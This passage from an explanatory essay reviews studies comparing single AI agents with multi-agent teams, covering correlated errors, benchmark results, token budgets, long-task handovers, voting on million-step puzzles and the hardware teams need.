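The team still has to recognise that answer. This is easy when a program can test code or check a proof, but much harder for a business plan. Suppose the team picks a correct answer with probability r whenever it has one, as in an earlier model of teams that *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) discusses. Its chance of success is then r times 89%, which is about 45% if r is one half. Choosing an answer at random brings the chance back to 20%. Voting succeeds less than 1% of the time if all the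 mistaken agents give the same wrong answer, because the right one then needs at least six of the ten votes.

The formula also assumes that the agents fail independently. If a model always solves the same fifth of the problems on a test and never solves the rest, its average is still 20%, but ten attempts solve no more problems than one. Copies of the same model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

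Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much this matters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of a small model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the variety in the answers of thirty debating agents was worth about 1.2 independent agents. On arithmetic word problems it was worth 1.8, compared with about six when the agents reconsidered only their own answers.

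Debate led some agents to correct their mistakes, but most of that improvement also appeared when agents reconsidered their answers without debating. Of the changes the researchers tested, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on useful variety. This supports the part of the patchwork argument that concerns different specialists, and is evidence against expecting much from many identical agents.

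### Parallel tasks and step-by-step tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of single agents and teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave every system the same tools and instructions. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. The second had a coordinator, and in the third the agents debated. The fourth was a hybrid that had a coordinator but also let the other agents message each other directly.

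| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the Web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

In the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer, separate agents did about 2% better than one and a team with a coordinator did 19% worse. Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but the results varied very widely.

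Financial analysis suited teams because different agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the list of available materials and a third did the crafting, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The worst team design lowered the success rate in these tasks by 70%.

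Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often tasks fail. Teams failed at tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Their statistical model suggests, as a practical rule, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this rule is fairly weak, because the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

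The comparison may not have held computing power equal either. Kim and colleagues report the same average number of reasoning tokens for single agents and teams, but teams with a coordinator took almost four times as many turns. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of a token limit enforced during each task. Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore have come from extra computation.

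### Comparisons with fixed budgets

Tran and Kiela set the same limit on thinking tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of team. They used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent's average accuracy | Best team design's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
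| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Teams did better only when the limit was too low for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela then replaced some of the tokens in the text that one of the models had to read with random ones. The single agent still did better than a team that worked through the question in steps when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the team did better at 70%. This fits the mathematical argument, in which a single agent's advantage is guaranteed only if it can use everything in its context.

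A simple use of extra computing power can beat an elaborate team of agents. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that design such teams automatically, comparing each team with a majority vote over five answers from a single model. The vote did better in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics with two of the strongest models.

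Jwalapuram and colleagues suspected that the tests were unfair to teams, so they created one meant to suit them. The model had to search long tables of share prices, work out when each of several investors would reach a target profit, and name the winner. The automatically designed teams still lost to the vote, but a team that the researchers designed usually won. In that team, separate agents handled each investor's case and saw only the prices they needed, and an ordinary program made the final comparison. According to Anchan and Sen, this design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%. The organisation of the work evidently mattered far more than the number of agents.

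Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model. They tested them in customer service, where an agent has to get information from a customer and follow a company's rules. Another model played the customer in about 7,950 conversations. The team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. It could use up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed for a fairly long conversation.

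The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met the researchers' basic technical checks and tied in the other. Under the 45% rule, it should have won in the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

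The team had a serious design fault, though. Its coordinator did not receive the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes requested tools that did not exist. The database agent carried out only a quarter of its instructions exactly as written. In a small trial, giving the coordinator the descriptions raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. With this fault fixed, the team would probably lose by less than 28 points. The fault is still a realistic example of lost context, since a single agent would have received the descriptions automatically.

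*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair, one planning and the other acting, on business software tasks. The pair did modestly better with weaker models, but cost more.

### Very long tasks

Anchan and Sen explain many of the conflicting results by comparing two problems. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, while a team loses some information at each handover between agents. A team should therefore do better once the task is long enough that the single agent's loss of reliability outweighs the information lost in handovers.

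They illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. They assume that its chance of error on each transaction starts at 1% and rises to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the hundredth. Each handover to a fresh agent adds a risk of about 2%. With these figures, a single agent has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of checking 100 transactions without a mistake, while twenty agents that check five each, one after another, have a 16% chance.

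Those numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured how quickly a real model lost accuracy as its context grew and how much it lost at each handover. From these measurements, they predicted that teams would do better than a single agent on ledgers with more than about 10 transactions. Teams did better at all three lengths tested, 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test ledgers short enough to favor a single agent, and they used only one model and one kind of task.

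In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this division of labour to an extreme. Their system solved the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. The reasoning models in an earlier study usually failed with more than five or six discs.

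A separate agent chose each move and saw only what it needed for that move. Several agents voted on every move until one answer was k votes ahead of the others. If each agent is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each agent is right 99% of the time, a system without voting would probably make a mistake within about 100 moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted or suspicious answers, because these often contained the same mistakes. Relatively small models were good enough.

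Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a team solved a problem no single agent could. But the researchers divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and a short conventional program can solve it perfectly. Few jobs come already divided into a million small steps, and a scientist's hardest task is often deciding what the next step should be.

### How large should a team be?

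Developers now offer very large teams of AI agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, in which a coordinator can direct up to 100 other agents, and its successor K2.6, which allows 300. Much smaller teams often seem more efficient. In the app-building tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent made the others use more tokens. These figures measure only token use, so a larger team could still produce a better app.

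Running more agents at once does not necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Gemini's agents spent less time waiting for each other or repeating work. *SwarmResearch* (2026) tested searches for better solutions to mathematical and computing problems on a fixed budget. Several short searches in parallel did better than one long search, up to a point that varied between tasks.

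### A team can share one computer

None of these results shows that intelligence needs several computers, because one computer can run a whole team.

In one comparison, Yang and Shi ran a model with 4 billion parameters on a laptop, first as a single agent and then as a team of three. The single agent succeeded in 94.7% of the telephone-support tasks and the team in 23.3%. The hardware was the same, so the difference came from how they organised the work. If the team had done better, that would have been evidence for using several agents, but not for using several computers.

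A single agent can often match a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes one agent that plays each role in turn during a long conversation. It performed as well as teams built from the same model and used less computation, because it could reuse stored results for text that each team member would have had to process again. A single agent checking a ledger could also write a summary, clear its context and carry on, which would give it the main advantage of handing the work to another agent.

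Copies of the same model can share one set of parameters, so only their caches take up extra memory. A team of different specialist models takes more space, but the computer can keep most of them on a disk. A fast solid-state drive can load a 17-gigabyte model in about two and a half seconds. That delay would be tolerable if the agents hand over every few minutes, but not if they exchange messages constantly.

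Some specialist helpers may also be very small. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a coordinator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, with helpers of 1.7 billion parameters each, and 23.6 with helpers almost twenty times as large. At 4 bits per parameter, the 8-billion and 1.7-billion models would together take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 5060. In tests by Kim and colleagues, however, strong helpers mattered more than a strong coordinator, so small helpers may not work for every task.

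A single agent can also need a lot of hardware. One that uses Kimi K3 needs the memory of dozens of gaming cards, even if it works alone. The number of agents is therefore a very poor guide to the number of computers needed.

More computers can make a team faster. If each vote in the Towers of Hanoi took one second, and each move needed about four votes, one computer collecting the votes one at a time would take about 50 days. Four computers voting at the same time would take 12 days. A thousand would be no faster, because each move has to wait for the previous one. A single graphics card could save much of the same time by working on four votes at once.

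The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe would still probably run on many computers, because its agents would belong to different businesses. A bank's agent can use records that the bank does not share, and a factory's agent can control the factory's machines. An affordable computer might run every model in the patchwork, but its owner would still need permission from the bank and the factory and a connection to both.
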